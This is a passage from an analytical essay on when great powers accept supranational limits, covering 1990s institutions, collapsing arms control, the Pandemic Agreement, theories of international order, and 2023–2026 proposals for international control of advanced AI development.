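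### The institutions of the 1990s

Governments did give new international bodies more authority over trade, chemical weapons and war crimes.

| Institution | What it can do against a state's wishes | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization (WTO), 1995 | Its rulings bind the loser unless every member, including the winner, rejects them | The final penalty is permission for the winner to impose trade sanctions |
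| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force 1997 | Its inspectors can visit any site at another member's request, unless three-quarters of the executive council object | The host can cover up sensitive equipment and restrict access |
| International Criminal Court (ICC), in force 2002 | It can prosecute people for crimes on a member's territory, even if their own country never joined | It has no police, and the United States, China and Russia are not members |

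Under the previous trade system, a government that lost a case could block the ruling. The WTO removed this veto and added an Appellate Body to hear appeals, which made it supranational by the test used here. Its rulings could change the policies of even the strongest members. In December 2003, President George W. Bush lifted tariffs on steel after the United States lost an appeal and the European Union threatened sanctions. The United States had wanted binding rulings largely because it expected to bring and win many cases.

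The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons completely, including for great powers. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes in 2017, and the United States finished in 2023. Both had already decided that they could do without these weapons, so their compliance is weak evidence that they would give up arms they value. No member has used its right to demand an inspection of a suspect site, and a 1998 American law lets the president refuse one on national security grounds. Still, the members can outvote a great power. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24, over Russia's opposition, to authorise the convention's inspectors to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

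Delegates in Rome adopted the statute of the International Criminal Court on 17 July 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The United States, China and Israel were among the seven. The United States had wanted the Security Council to control which cases the court could hear, an arrangement that would have let any permanent member protect its own citizens. Under the statute, the council can suspend a case for a year at a time, but only by passing a resolution, so a permanent member can veto a suspension but cannot block a prosecution on its own.

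The United States objects mainly to the ICC's authority over citizens of non-members. Supranational bodies normally bind only states that have agreed to join, and the United States never did. The court's defenders answer that any country may try foreigners for crimes committed on its soil, and that members have passed this power to the court. The legal argument is strong, but the court still claims the right to try a great power's soldiers without that power's consent.

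### A reform programme without a government behind it

The most ambitious plan of the period came from the Commission on Global Governance, a group of 28 public figures led by Ingvar Carlsson, a Swedish prime minister, and Shridath Ramphal, a former secretary-general of the Commonwealth. Its 1995 report, *Our Global Neighbourhood*, proposed a UN volunteer force of up to 10,000, an Economic Security Council and international charges on activities such as currency trading. The commission wanted the permanent members of the UN Security Council to use the veto only in exceptional cases, and then to phase it out. It stressed that it was not proposing a world government, and its plan was much more modest than the federalists' plans had been.

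The commission asked the General Assembly to call a world conference in 1998 and hoped governments would ratify its results by 2000, but the conference never took place.

Hostile public opinion does not explain this. In polls that Edward Elmendorf and Haoran Sun compiled for a 2015 paper on Seton Hall University's website, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the UN rose from 56% in 1985 to 76% in 1994. In 1995, 26% saw the UN as a threat to their constitutional rights, but 63% did not. Despite this goodwill, there was little pressure to change the UN.

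Low rivalry may therefore have made agreement easier while removing the reason to attempt anything more ambitious. Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons when a war between their countries still seemed possible. In the 1990s, when abolition would have been less risky to try, neither Washington nor Moscow proposed it. Another possible explanation is that the United States no longer had an equal, so it had less to gain by accepting limits on itself. Evidence from the 1990s alone is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations. Lost urgency cannot be a complete explanation, however, because governments completed the Chemical Weapons Convention and the ICC's statute without a crisis to force them.

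### How the agreements came apart

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would have extended the 1963 ban to underground tests. The US Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999, even though India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which should have made the treaty seem more urgent. In the Senate, 48 members voted for it, 19 short of the 67 needed, and 51 voted against. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect very small explosions and thought the United States might need to test its own ageing weapons. Four months before the vote, 76% of Americans had held a favourable view of the UN.

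| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1999 | The US Senate rejects the test ban |
| May 2002 | The United States announces that it will not join the ICC |
| June 2002 | The United States leaves the ABM Treaty |
| August 2019 | The INF Treaty ends |
| December 2019 | The WTO's Appellate Body can no longer hear new appeals |
| November 2023 | Russia withdraws its ratification of the test ban |
| February 2026 | New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expires |
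| October 2026 | The United States imposes sanctions on the whole ICC |

In each of the first three events, the US government decided it was better off without the constraint. Renewed rivalry cannot explain these events, because relations between the great powers were still fairly good at the time.

Rivalry played a larger part in the later withdrawals from arms control treaties. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned, and Russia denied the accusation. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States had no right to check on site. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was building many missiles of the banned type. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019.

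The WTO could adopt a ruling over a member's objection, but it needed every member's consent to appoint judges to its Appellate Body. One state could therefore stop appeals by refusing to replace judges as their terms ended. The Obama administration blocked one judge in 2016, and the Trump administration blocked every appointment. Both accused the body of exceeding its powers, and American officials particularly disliked rulings that made it harder to act against Chinese subsidies. In December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three judges it needed to hear a case. It now has none, so a losing government can keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing it. The European Union, China and others have set up a substitute among themselves, but the United States has not joined it.

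### After New START

American and Russian nuclear stockpiles have fallen dramatically since the Cold War under a series of treaties, as Liang and Kimball noted in *New START on the Brink* (2026). New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed each to inspect the other up to 18 times a year.

In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. President Donald Trump called this a good idea, but his government had not formally replied when the treaty ended on 5 February 2026, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Trump said he wanted a better treaty. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. This arrangement is level 2 at most, and it is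 less secure than the Cold War version because neither side has promised the other anything.

By October 2026, for the first time since the 1970s, Washington and Moscow had no treaty limiting their arsenals, no informal understanding and no talks on a new treaty, according to *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. A few agreements to prevent accidents and misunderstandings remained, including one from 1971.

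China is now the main difficulty. The Trump administration wants it included in any new agreement, while Beijing says that the two larger powers should cut first. Simple algebra shows why three powers may find limits harder than two did. Let $U$, $R$ and $C$ be the arsenals of the United States, Russia and China. Suppose Washington insists on matching both rivals together, and Moscow insists on matching Washington:

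$$U \ge R + C \quad \text{and} \quad R \ge U$$

Both can be true only if China has no weapons. No government has stated its aims so rigidly, and each could settle for enough weapons to retaliate instead of a matching number. Snidal found that concern over relative gains matters less among several states, but that gives little reason for optimism when one of three states fears the other two combined.

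Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date. They announced no arms control talks, and Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

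### The sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The three leaders did agree about international courts. Their declaration called for "respect for immunities of State officials", which Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, describes as a rebuke of the ICC. The court has had a warrant out for Putin since 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children. China had already told the court's members that sitting heads of state have absolute immunity from criminal prosecution. Better relations among great powers can therefore work against a supranational body that threatens all of them.

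The United States helped the court in 2023, when the Biden administration shared evidence of Russian war crimes with it, according to The Jewish Press' *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026). But in 2024 the court issued warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, and in February 2025 Trump ordered sanctions on its officials. On 9 October 2026 he extended them to the court itself. ETV Bharat's *US Hits International Criminal Court With Sweeping Sanctions* (2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," and as expecting allies to rein the court in.

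Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that a licence allows the court to keep operating for 180 days, which the State Department said would give members time to address American concerns. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls the arrangement an ultimatum. Washington wants the court to prosecute only citizens of its member states. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026) quotes diplomats as saying that the 125 members were unlikely to grant such a blanket exemption, though some thought the members could clarify the position of sitting leaders.

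The court depends on banks and software companies that the United States can reach with sanctions. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* reports that the court has replaced Microsoft products and paid part of its staff's salaries early, and that seven countries have announced their withdrawal in the past year. The sanctions take effect on 7 April 2027, but an amendment to the statute could not come to a vote before December 2027, so the members cannot meet the main American demand in time even if they want to. A great power may therefore be able to cripple the court without ever having joined it or having a veto over it.

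### Covid-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

Covid-19 killed millions of people and disrupted almost every country when relations between the United States and China were already poor. The pandemic is therefore a good test of whether a shared disaster can create an opportunity for supranational governance despite rivalry.

At first it seemed to. In March 2021 more than twenty heads of government, including those of Britain, France and Germany, joined the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) in calling for a pandemic treaty. They compared the moment to the 1940s, when leaders had built the UN system. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders did not sign. That May an independent panel, which the WHO had set up at its members' request, recommended letting the WHO investigate outbreaks in any country, with access to sites at short notice. This power would have been level 3, and it would have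 addressed a real problem, because China had delayed and restricted the investigation into the virus's origin. Two months later China rejected the WHO's plan for a second phase of that investigation.

The WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after a committee approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. It contains no right to inspect a country without its consent, and it states that nothing in it allows the WHO to impose lockdowns or vaccination mandates. Its most substantial surviving commitment is that, in a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests. According to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, a Canadian article hostile to the agreement, the manufacturers would donate at least half of this and sell the rest at affordable prices.

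The United States took no part in the final negotiations, and its withdrawal from the WHO took effect on 22 January 2026. Russia abstained in the committee.

The main dispute since then has been between rich and poor countries. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) explains that wealthy states want scientists to get data on new pathogens quickly and easily, as they did in January 2020. Poorer states remember waiting for vaccines while rich ones bought several times what they needed. They want a guarantee that if they share a sample, they will receive the products that companies develop from it. The two sides left these rules to an annex so that they could adopt the rest. (The headline is wrong about the signing, because states cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex.)

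The shock led governments to consider stronger powers for the WHO, but rivalry limited what they would accept. China did not want outside investigators, and the United States eventually left the organization. The delay probably mattered too, since four years passed between the leaders' appeal and the agreement, and by then most governments had turned to other problems. The quarrel over vaccines would have been hard to settle even if the great powers had been on good terms.

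Negotiators missed their first deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex, in May 2026. A UN declaration that autumn called on them to finish it urgently, according to Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026). Their latest round ended on 13 November without a final text, and they are now aiming for May 2027, as the WHO announced in *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If they succeed, 60 states will have to ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

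## Whether such windows recur: explanations tested on the cases

The Covid-19 pandemic was at least the fourth shock since 1914 after which governments seriously considered giving an international body new powers. People who say that such moments recur usually cite the famous ones, which makes the pattern look more regular than it was.

The table below follows a wider rule. A case qualifies if a war between great powers, a crisis close to one, a new weapon or a global disaster might have opened a window, whether or not it did. A case also qualifies if a legislature, summit or international conference formally debated limits on great powers at level 3 of the scale or above. (Eisenhower's Open Skies plan of 1955 and Johnson's missile freeze of 1964 would qualify on a loose reading, and would add two more failures.)

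The levels are those that applied, or would have applied, to the great powers. The United Nations therefore gets only a 1, although the Security Council can bind smaller states. Each window runs from when governments began to take the idea seriously to the vote, walkout or refusal that ended serious talks. All the entries are judgements, and a historian could reasonably disagree with some.

| Case | Shock | Rivalry | Elite support | Public support | Level proposed / reached | Window |
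|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | First World War | Low among the victors | Most US senators, divided over terms | Probably broad, but no polls | 1 / 1, without the US | 16 months, to March 1920 |
| League air force | Fear of bombers, no single event | Rising | French government, some British politicians | Broad for disarmament, unclear for this | 4 / none | Doubtful, 20 months of talks |
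| United Nations | Second World War | Low until 1946 | US Senate, 89 to 2 | 60% to 81% of Americans | 1 / 1 | 5 years, to mid-1947 |
| Atomic control | Atomic bomb | Rising | US government, leading scientists | 14% to 54% of Americans, depending on the question | 4 / none | 13 months, to December 1946 |
| World federation | Atomic bomb | High by 1947 | 22 US senators, no government | 17% to 63% of Americans, depending on the question | 5 / none | None |
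| The 1950s | Soviet bomb, Korean War, hydrogen bombs | High | Very little | Little organised demand | None / none | None |
| General disarmament, 1959–62 | No single event | High | Both superpowers, on paper | Unclear | Near 5 / none | Doubtful, 3 years of talks |
| Test ban, 1962–63 | Cuban missile crisis | High | Both leaders, US Senate 80 to 19 | Widespread fear of fallout | 3 / 2 | 10 months, for level 2 only |
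| Nuclear freeze | US build-up and talk of winnable nuclear war | High | Churches, unions and the US House, but not the president | 72% of Americans | 3 / none | 18 months, to autumn 1983 |
| Nuclear cuts, from 1986 | Soviet reform | Falling | Both leaders | Unclear | 3 / 3, for one class of missile | 10 months for abolition, years for smaller cuts |
| Institutions of the 1990s | No new shock | Low | Most governments | 76% of Americans liked the UN | 3 / 3, for chemical weapons | About 8 years |
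| Complete test ban | Indian and Pakistani tests, 1998 | Low | 48 of 100 US senators | Unclear | 3 / none | None in the US Senate |
| Pandemic Agreement | Covid-19 | High | Over 20 leaders, but not those of the US, China or Russia | Unclear | 3 / 1, not in force | At most 4 years, from March 2021 |

People often conflate the claim that windows recur with the claim that a window can put a great power's most important technology under supranational authority.

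Windows recur, at least in the loose sense that governments took ambitious proposals seriously in 1918, 1942, 1945, 1986 and 2021, and the US House voted for a nuclear freeze in 1983. But they follow no schedule, and none clearly opened for anything above level 2 between 1947 and the freeze campaign of 1982. Ikenberry, in *Power, Order, and Change in World Politics*, gives a reason to doubt that they form a cycle: technology, ideas and the character of states change over the centuries and do not return to where they were.

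The claim about technology has much less support. Great powers have formally discussed supranational control of weapons three times, over France's plan for bombers in 1932, the atomic plans of 1946, and the principles for general disarmament in 1961 and 1962. All three attempts failed. The most they have accepted for their own weapons is level 3, in the 1987 missile treaty and the chemical weapons ban, both agreed when rivalry was low or falling.

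The short length of the windows is a separate problem. Most of those that opened while rivalry was high or rising closed within two years, whereas General Groves thought in 1946 that the stages of atomic control would take at least five years.

### Mearsheimer: institutions reflect power

These results fit the American political scientist John Mearsheimer's argument in *The False Promise of International Institutions*. He starts from the premise that no higher authority can protect states from one another, so each has to fear the rest. Each state therefore worries that its rivals will cheat or gain more than it does. He concludes that great powers will create and obey only those institutions that suit their share of power, and that the institutions will have little effect of their own.

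Most of the cases on the right-hand side of the table fit this explanation. The five permanent members kept their vetoes, the Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep their nuclear weapons, and the United States shut down appeals at the World Trade Organization once it disliked the rulings. Great powers accepted inspectors for chemical weapons after they had already decided they could do without the weapons.

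Realism, the theory that power drives world politics, explains the proposals less well. If institutions matter so little, it is odd that officials put so much effort into designing them. Keohane and Martin (1995) made this their main objection, asking why major states invest in expanding institutions that have no significance. By their account, Mearsheimer answers that American policymakers dislike realism and so adopt a theory they like better.

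This answer is weak for the 1940s. The political scientist John Ruggie points out that American policymakers had institutional aims after the war, including the UN, NATO and European unification, and pursued them despite consistent realist opposition. They were not naive about power, since they insisted on a veto for their own country. Mearsheimer could more plausibly reply that these officials expected institutions to be useful to a strong country, but that would concede that institutions have some effect.

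Stacie Goddard argues in *The Outsiders* that joining international institutions did not restrain countries such as China and Russia that wanted to change the existing order, and even helped them find allies and gain leverage over trading partners. She says membership did influence which strategies they chose. On this view, an institution can have a large influence on a great power without stopping it from doing what it most wants to do.

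Mearsheimer's theory is therefore a good guide to how far great powers will go toward supranational governance, but it is much less useful for predicting when they will start negotiating. Power was unequal and states were fearful throughout the century, so those conditions alone don't explain why windows opened only occasionally.

### Ikenberry: victors bind themselves

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) explains the timing by arguing that a major war destroys the old rules and leaves the winner with what he calls a windfall of power. In his account, the winner can dominate the other states, abandon them, or try to build an order that lasts. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, so a winner that wants their cooperation has to reassure them. It joins institutions that limit its own freedom, and in exchange the others accept rules that favour it and may outlast its lead.

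Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution, which limits what the winner of an election can do and so makes losing tolerable. He expects the bargain to go furthest when the gap in power is large and the states are democracies, because democracies can make commitments that are harder to undo.

The two world wars fit his timing well. So does his best example of binding, the European Coal and Steel Community of the early 1950s. France wanted protection against a reviving Germany, so the two countries and their partners put coal and steel, the basis of any war industry, under a common authority. That was close to level 4, and it worked. But West Germany had no army when it signed, and American troops were protecting both countries.

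Whether the theory applies to rivals is much less clear. Glaser (2019) criticises the concept of a liberal international order for focusing on relations among members rather than between members and outsiders. In 1946 the gap in power had the opposite effect to what Ikenberry expects, because the American atomic monopoly made the staging problem worse. In the 1990s, by Ikenberry's account, the United States led its nearest rival by a larger margin than any leading state in three centuries, yet it rejected the test ban and the International Criminal Court.

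The theory also does not explain some openings. No major war preceded the freeze campaign or the call for a pandemic treaty. Ikenberry counts the end of the Cold War as a postwar moment. That is reasonable for the institutions of the 1990s, but Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons before either side had won.

Critics have mostly attacked the idea that institutions bind the strongest state. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's book but doubts its central claim about binding institutions. The American Prospect lists times when Washington ignored its own institutions, such as its exit from the Bretton Woods exchange-rate system in the early 1970s, the invasions of Grenada and Panama, and the bombing of Kosovo without UN approval. Stuenkel (2015), in *Book review*, relays a related point from the political scientist Nuno Monteiro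 that other states rarely tried to balance American power, but it is hard to show that they held back because of rules rather than because the American military was so much stronger.

Ikenberry has conceded much of this. In a 2019 preface to *After Victory*, he distinguished a strong version of his argument, in which institutions prevent the United States from acting alone, from a weak one, in which it can act alone but loses legitimacy and cooperation by doing so. He found the weak version more plausible after the Iraq War, and read President Bush's second term as an attempt to retreat from acting alone because of these consequences. He also admitted that the theory had neglected domestic politics, which Donald Trump's election in 2016 made hard to ignore.

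The weak version is probably right, but it would do little to reassure anyone relying on an institution to control a dangerous weapon, because a state that leaves and suffers the consequences still has the weapon.

### Deudney and Wendt: pressure towards larger units

The American political scientists Daniel Deudney and Alexander Wendt look at a longer period. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (Craig 2008) summarises Deudney's book *Bounding Power*. Deudney's premise is that tribes, fiefdoms and other small units have combined into larger ones when new weapons made fighting among them suicidal. Nuclear weapons have now made war among states suicidal too, so states have the same reason to combine. Deudney does not think they are bound to do so, and says they may put up with the present system until it ends in a nuclear war.

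The 1950s are the hardest case for Deudney's explanation. A hydrogen bomb can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, so if destructive weapons opened windows, the largest should have opened then. But Craig notes that few people in the West called for a new kind of government. The realists Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau concluded around 1960 that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, but neither could say how to create one while the United States and the Soviet Union refused.

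Critics usually object that countries with such different cultures and beliefs could never agree on a common government. Deudney replies that quarrelling groups with different beliefs have formed states many times, and that it would be surprising if the process stopped short of the whole planet. This is a fair answer about culture, but many of those states grew by conquest, which is no longer usable between countries that can destroy each other with nuclear weapons. The table has no example of great powers merging by consent.

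(Kant had a different worry, that nobody could escape or overthrow a world tyranny. Deudney answers that a world government would have no foreign enemies, and so would lack the usual excuse for conscription and repression.)

Wendt makes a bolder claim. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, argues that people and groups want others to recognise them as having rights, and will struggle until they get it. While there is no authority above states, they can pursue that struggle by war, and the competition keeps making war more destructive. The pressure moves the world through five stages:

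1. A system of states, in which states see one another as enemies and recognise no rights.
2. A society of states, which respect one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
3. A world society, in which states settle disputes without violence.
4. Collective security, in which they also defend one another.
5. A world state, which can enforce everyone's rights.

Wendt thinks every stage before the final one is unstable. Under collective security, for example, a state can still change its mind and rearm, so its recognition of others depends on its goodwill. He guesses that a world state will emerge within about 100 years, although his argument doesn't depend on the date.

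He says the great powers are arguably the greatest obstacle, since they already enjoy most of the benefits of recognition without accepting limits. But he argues that they will not stay safe, because as destructive weapons spread, small states and armed groups will be able to threaten them, and weaker states may combine into new great powers. A rational great power would then prefer enforceable rights for everyone to a growing number of threats.

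So far the great powers have responded differently, for example with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restrained other countries but left their own arsenals in place. Wendt named North Korea as an example of the coming threat. It has since tested nuclear weapons, but no great power has offered to give up any sovereignty in response. The great powers have not completed stage four either, as the failure of the UN's planned forces showed, so the step Wendt calls the most difficult in his argument remains untested.

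A few decades of contrary evidence do not refute Wendt, because he allows for setbacks and expects each one to lead eventually to a larger advance. The table is therefore hardly evidence for or against his theory. Shannon and Wendt (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, debated whether an inevitable outcome leaves any room for human choice. Wendt's original article holds that people's choices affect how and how quickly the outcome is reached, but not what it will be, and Wendt (2015) still defended that conclusion in a talk at Hiram College. Even if he is right about the eventual outcome, his theory does little to help judge whether a proposal will succeed in the next ten years.

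### Leaders, timing and procedure

A fourth explanation is that the outcome of a window depends mostly on particular people, deadlines and voting rules. Zaidi and Dafoe found that atomic policy in the 1940s involved "muddling through" far more than grand strategy, and that officials pursued short-term aims with poor information. If this is typical, the outcome is often undecided until late in the window.

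Many near misses support this. The League treaty fell seven votes short in the Senate, the House rejected the nuclear freeze by two votes in 1982, and the Reykjavik talks broke down over the word "laboratory".

But each near miss would have produced a fairly modest result, and none was at level 4 or 5. Even at Reykjavik, a signed agreement would still have left nuclear abolition a long way off.

Zaidi and Dafoe seem to accept the main objection, since they think better policymaking alone would probably not have saved international control in 1946. They reply that the episode is roughly one observation, and that a single large shock to the decision process could still have changed it. They therefore recommend studying how officials formed their beliefs and reacted to news, rather than drawing lessons mainly from the outcome. This advice is sensible, but it favours explanations based on individuals,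 because a historian reading memos will always find someone who could have acted differently.

The four explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they best explain different columns of the table. Wars and new weapons account for many of the openings, though a frightening weapon was not enough in the 1950s. Mearsheimer best explains why great powers stop at level 3, while leaders and procedure can determine whether they get that far. Nothing in the table suggests that a gifted leader could have carried a level 4 plan through a period of rising rivalry.

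### How little the cases can prove

Suppose the three failures of 1932, 1946 and 1961–62 were like three tosses of the same biased coin. Before looking at them, an observer treats every chance of success between 0% and 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After $s$ successes in $n$ attempts, the estimated chance of success next time is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2} = \frac{0+1}{3+2} = \frac{1}{5}$$

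This 20% estimate is very uncertain. After three failures, the probability that the true chance of success is below $p$ is $1-(1-p)^4$. Setting this to 2.5% and 97.5% gives a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 60%. The data are therefore consistent both with such proposals almost always failing and with their succeeding more often than not.

The estimate of 1 in 5 also depends heavily on the prior. It assumes a uniform prior, whose average of 50% is high for a proposal that a great power hand over its most important weapon. A sceptic who started at 10%, as if after eight earlier failures, would now be at about 8%. Three cases are too few to bring the two estimates close together.

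It also matters which cases count.

| Cases counted | Estimated chance next time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One failure | 33% | 1% to 84% |
| Three failures | 20% | 0.6% to 60% |
| Five failures | 14% | 0.4% to 46% |
| Three failures and one success | 33% | 5% to 72% |

The first row is relevant because the attempts were not independent. The atomic plans borrowed from the aviation plans, and the disarmament talks of 1961 and 1962 repeated the 1946 dispute over inspectors between the same two rivals. If one cause produced all three failures, they provide little more evidence than a single case would.

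The last row counts the European Coal and Steel Community as a success, which raises the estimate from 20% to 33%. There are good reasons to leave it out, since West Germany was not a great power in 1951 and coal and steel were no longer the most important military technology, but the decision is debatable.

Selective memory makes these explanations harder to test. Writers return to the League and the Baruch Plan because they were dramatic and well documented. Few people remember the proposals that officials dropped after one meeting, and arrangements that work soon stop looking radical. Overlooking the dropped proposals makes radical plans seem more likely to succeed, while overlooking the working arrangements makes them seem less likely to, and nobody knows which error is larger.

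The evidence is also mostly American. Almost all the polls in the table were of Americans, and most of the private memos come from Washington. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians have done relatively little work on the Soviet side of the atomic talks. An agreement needs at least two willing governments, and for each Cold War window there is little evidence of whether the Soviet government was willing. In some of the cases the table counts as openings, Moscow may never have been open to an agreement.

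### Signs that a window is opening or closing

The cases do suggest some things to watch for. Most concern whether governments and voters accept a specific cost.

| What to watch | A window may be opening if | It may be closing if |
|---|---|---|
| Official proposals | A great power offers a text that would bind itself, and its rival suggests changes | The rival answers with an opposite plan, and neither will discuss alternatives |
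| Inspection | A state admits foreign inspectors to military sites | A state suspends inspections it had accepted |
| First moves | A government gives up something useful before its rival does | Each side insists that the other go first |
| Opinion polls | A majority survives when the question names the cost | Support drops sharply once people hear the cost |
| Legislatures | Enough members commit themselves to a binding text | Members sign only non-binding resolutions |
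| Competing policies | Officials have no developed alternative | The government adopts an alliance or weapons programme for the same problem |
| Existing bodies | Great powers renew treaties and fill vacant posts | They let treaties lapse or block appointments |

Inspection and first moves are probably the most informative, because they are hard to fake. The Soviet Union agreed to inspection of its military exercises in September 1986, 15 months before the missile treaty. In 1946, by contrast, the United States kept making bombs and the Soviet Union admitted no inspectors.

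Polls are useful only if they are specific, because a question that states no conditions mostly measures goodwill. Support for the nuclear freeze, for example, fell by more than half when the question mentioned a Soviet advantage.

The size of a movement tends to be a late sign of whether a window is open. The United World Federalists still had most of their members in 1951, after Congress had lost interest. A shock is a poor sign too, since the hydrogen bomb did not open a window.

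In 2008, Craig forecast that interest in world government could fade if the United States used its power more generously, if existing organisations got better at handling global problems, or if a new power such as China rose quickly and started another Cold War. Interest could grow if Washington kept trying to run the world alone or if global problems got worse. Covid-19 later coincided with rivalry between the United States and China, so on Craig's account the pandemic could have raised interest while the rivalry lowered it. The result was the Pandemic Agreement, which left out the inspections that experts had recommended.

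One such case can't validate the signs, which come from the same small set of episodes as everything else here. Anyone who uses them should write down in advance what would count as an opening and by what date, because after a failure almost any event can look like an early warning.

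## Proposals for international control of advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They wanted an international authority to inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and to restrict how companies released the results. Their proposal was at level 3 of the scale, limits with international inspection. They did not say which states would belong, how those states would vote, or what would happen if a great power refused to admit inspectors.

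Several private groups have since tried to answer these questions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, from January 2026, sets out a joint project led by the United States. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, presents "Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

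| | Draft treaty | Joint project | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What great powers give up | Large-scale training of new AI, perhaps for decades | The US shares ownership of AGI, and China stops its own largest projects or loses AI trade | Secrecy about AI research, and sole control of their data centres |
| Members | The US and China, then as many states as possible | The US and eight allies, with others free to buy in | The US and China, with other states almost voteless |
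| Voting | The US and China each have a veto | By share of ownership, with 52% for the US | No set procedure |
| Checking | Inspectors at every large group of AI chips | Oversight of large training runs outside the project | Mutual audits of nearly all AI chips |
| Enforcement | Sanctions, then sabotage or attack | Exclusion from AI trade | Each side can destroy the other's computing power |
| Level | 3 | 4 | 3 |

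### The draft treaty of 2025

The treaty would ban training an AI with more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, which is slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Training runs above $10^{22}$ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Within 120 days, governments would have to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and gather them in declared facilities. Companies could still own the chips and use them to run existing AI.

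Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the $10^{24}$ limit, so smaller groups of chips look fairly safe to leave alone. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After four years, the same chips could produce the ability that originally required the full limit in about nine days ($730/3^4$). The treaty therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable. To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they work.

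The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, each with a veto. The council could amend the treaty for all the treaty's other members without their consent. The treaty is therefore supranational for those members but intergovernmental for the two great powers, an arrangement much like that of the UN Security Council.

The veto also leaves a serious gap in the inspections, because the council must unanimously approve any inspection of a suspected secret site. The United States or China could therefore block a search of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, no single member can block such an inspection.

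If a state seemed to be building superintelligence, any member could sabotage or bomb the project, normally after trying sanctions. The others would promise not to retaliate. A nuclear-armed state seems unlikely to keep this promise after an attack on its own data centres. Before leaving, a member would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips, but nobody could force a great power to do so.

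Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their proposal does not exist. They think it would appear if leaders understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction should motivate them. This is optimistic, because American and Soviet leaders knew in 1946 what atomic bombs could do, and each side still preferred having the bomb to trusting the other.

### Testing the stages

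Scher and colleagues set out a six-stage path for the treaty, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. It starts with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. In the second stage, the two governments exchange the locations and capacities of data centres each year and warn each other of large training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The full treaty takes effect in the fourth stage, and the last two are for making superintelligence safe and then building it.

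The exchange of locations resembles the survey of atomic sites that the Soviet Union resisted in 1946, but it is easier to accept. Both sides would reveal similar information at the same time, and less of it would be new to the other side. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably already find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100 chips. If the talks then failed, neither side would have lost much.

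The staging problem arises again when training has to stop. The treaty proposal estimates that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A secret Chinese project could therefore erase the American lead if it ran undetected for six months, but most of the lead would remain if inspectors caught the project after two. Inspectors have to detect a secret project much faster than the rival can catch up, which is harder when the lead is narrower.

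China would instead object that a halt would leave American companies with the best existing models, much as Johnson's missile freeze would have preserved an American lead.

The trade-off between transparency and security is harder to avoid. AI chips are used throughout the economy, and the same chip can train a new system or run an existing one, so inspectors need close access to a lot of sensitive work. The treaty allows lighter inspection of military and intelligence data centres, which would protect secrets but weaken checks at the sites best suited to hiding violations.

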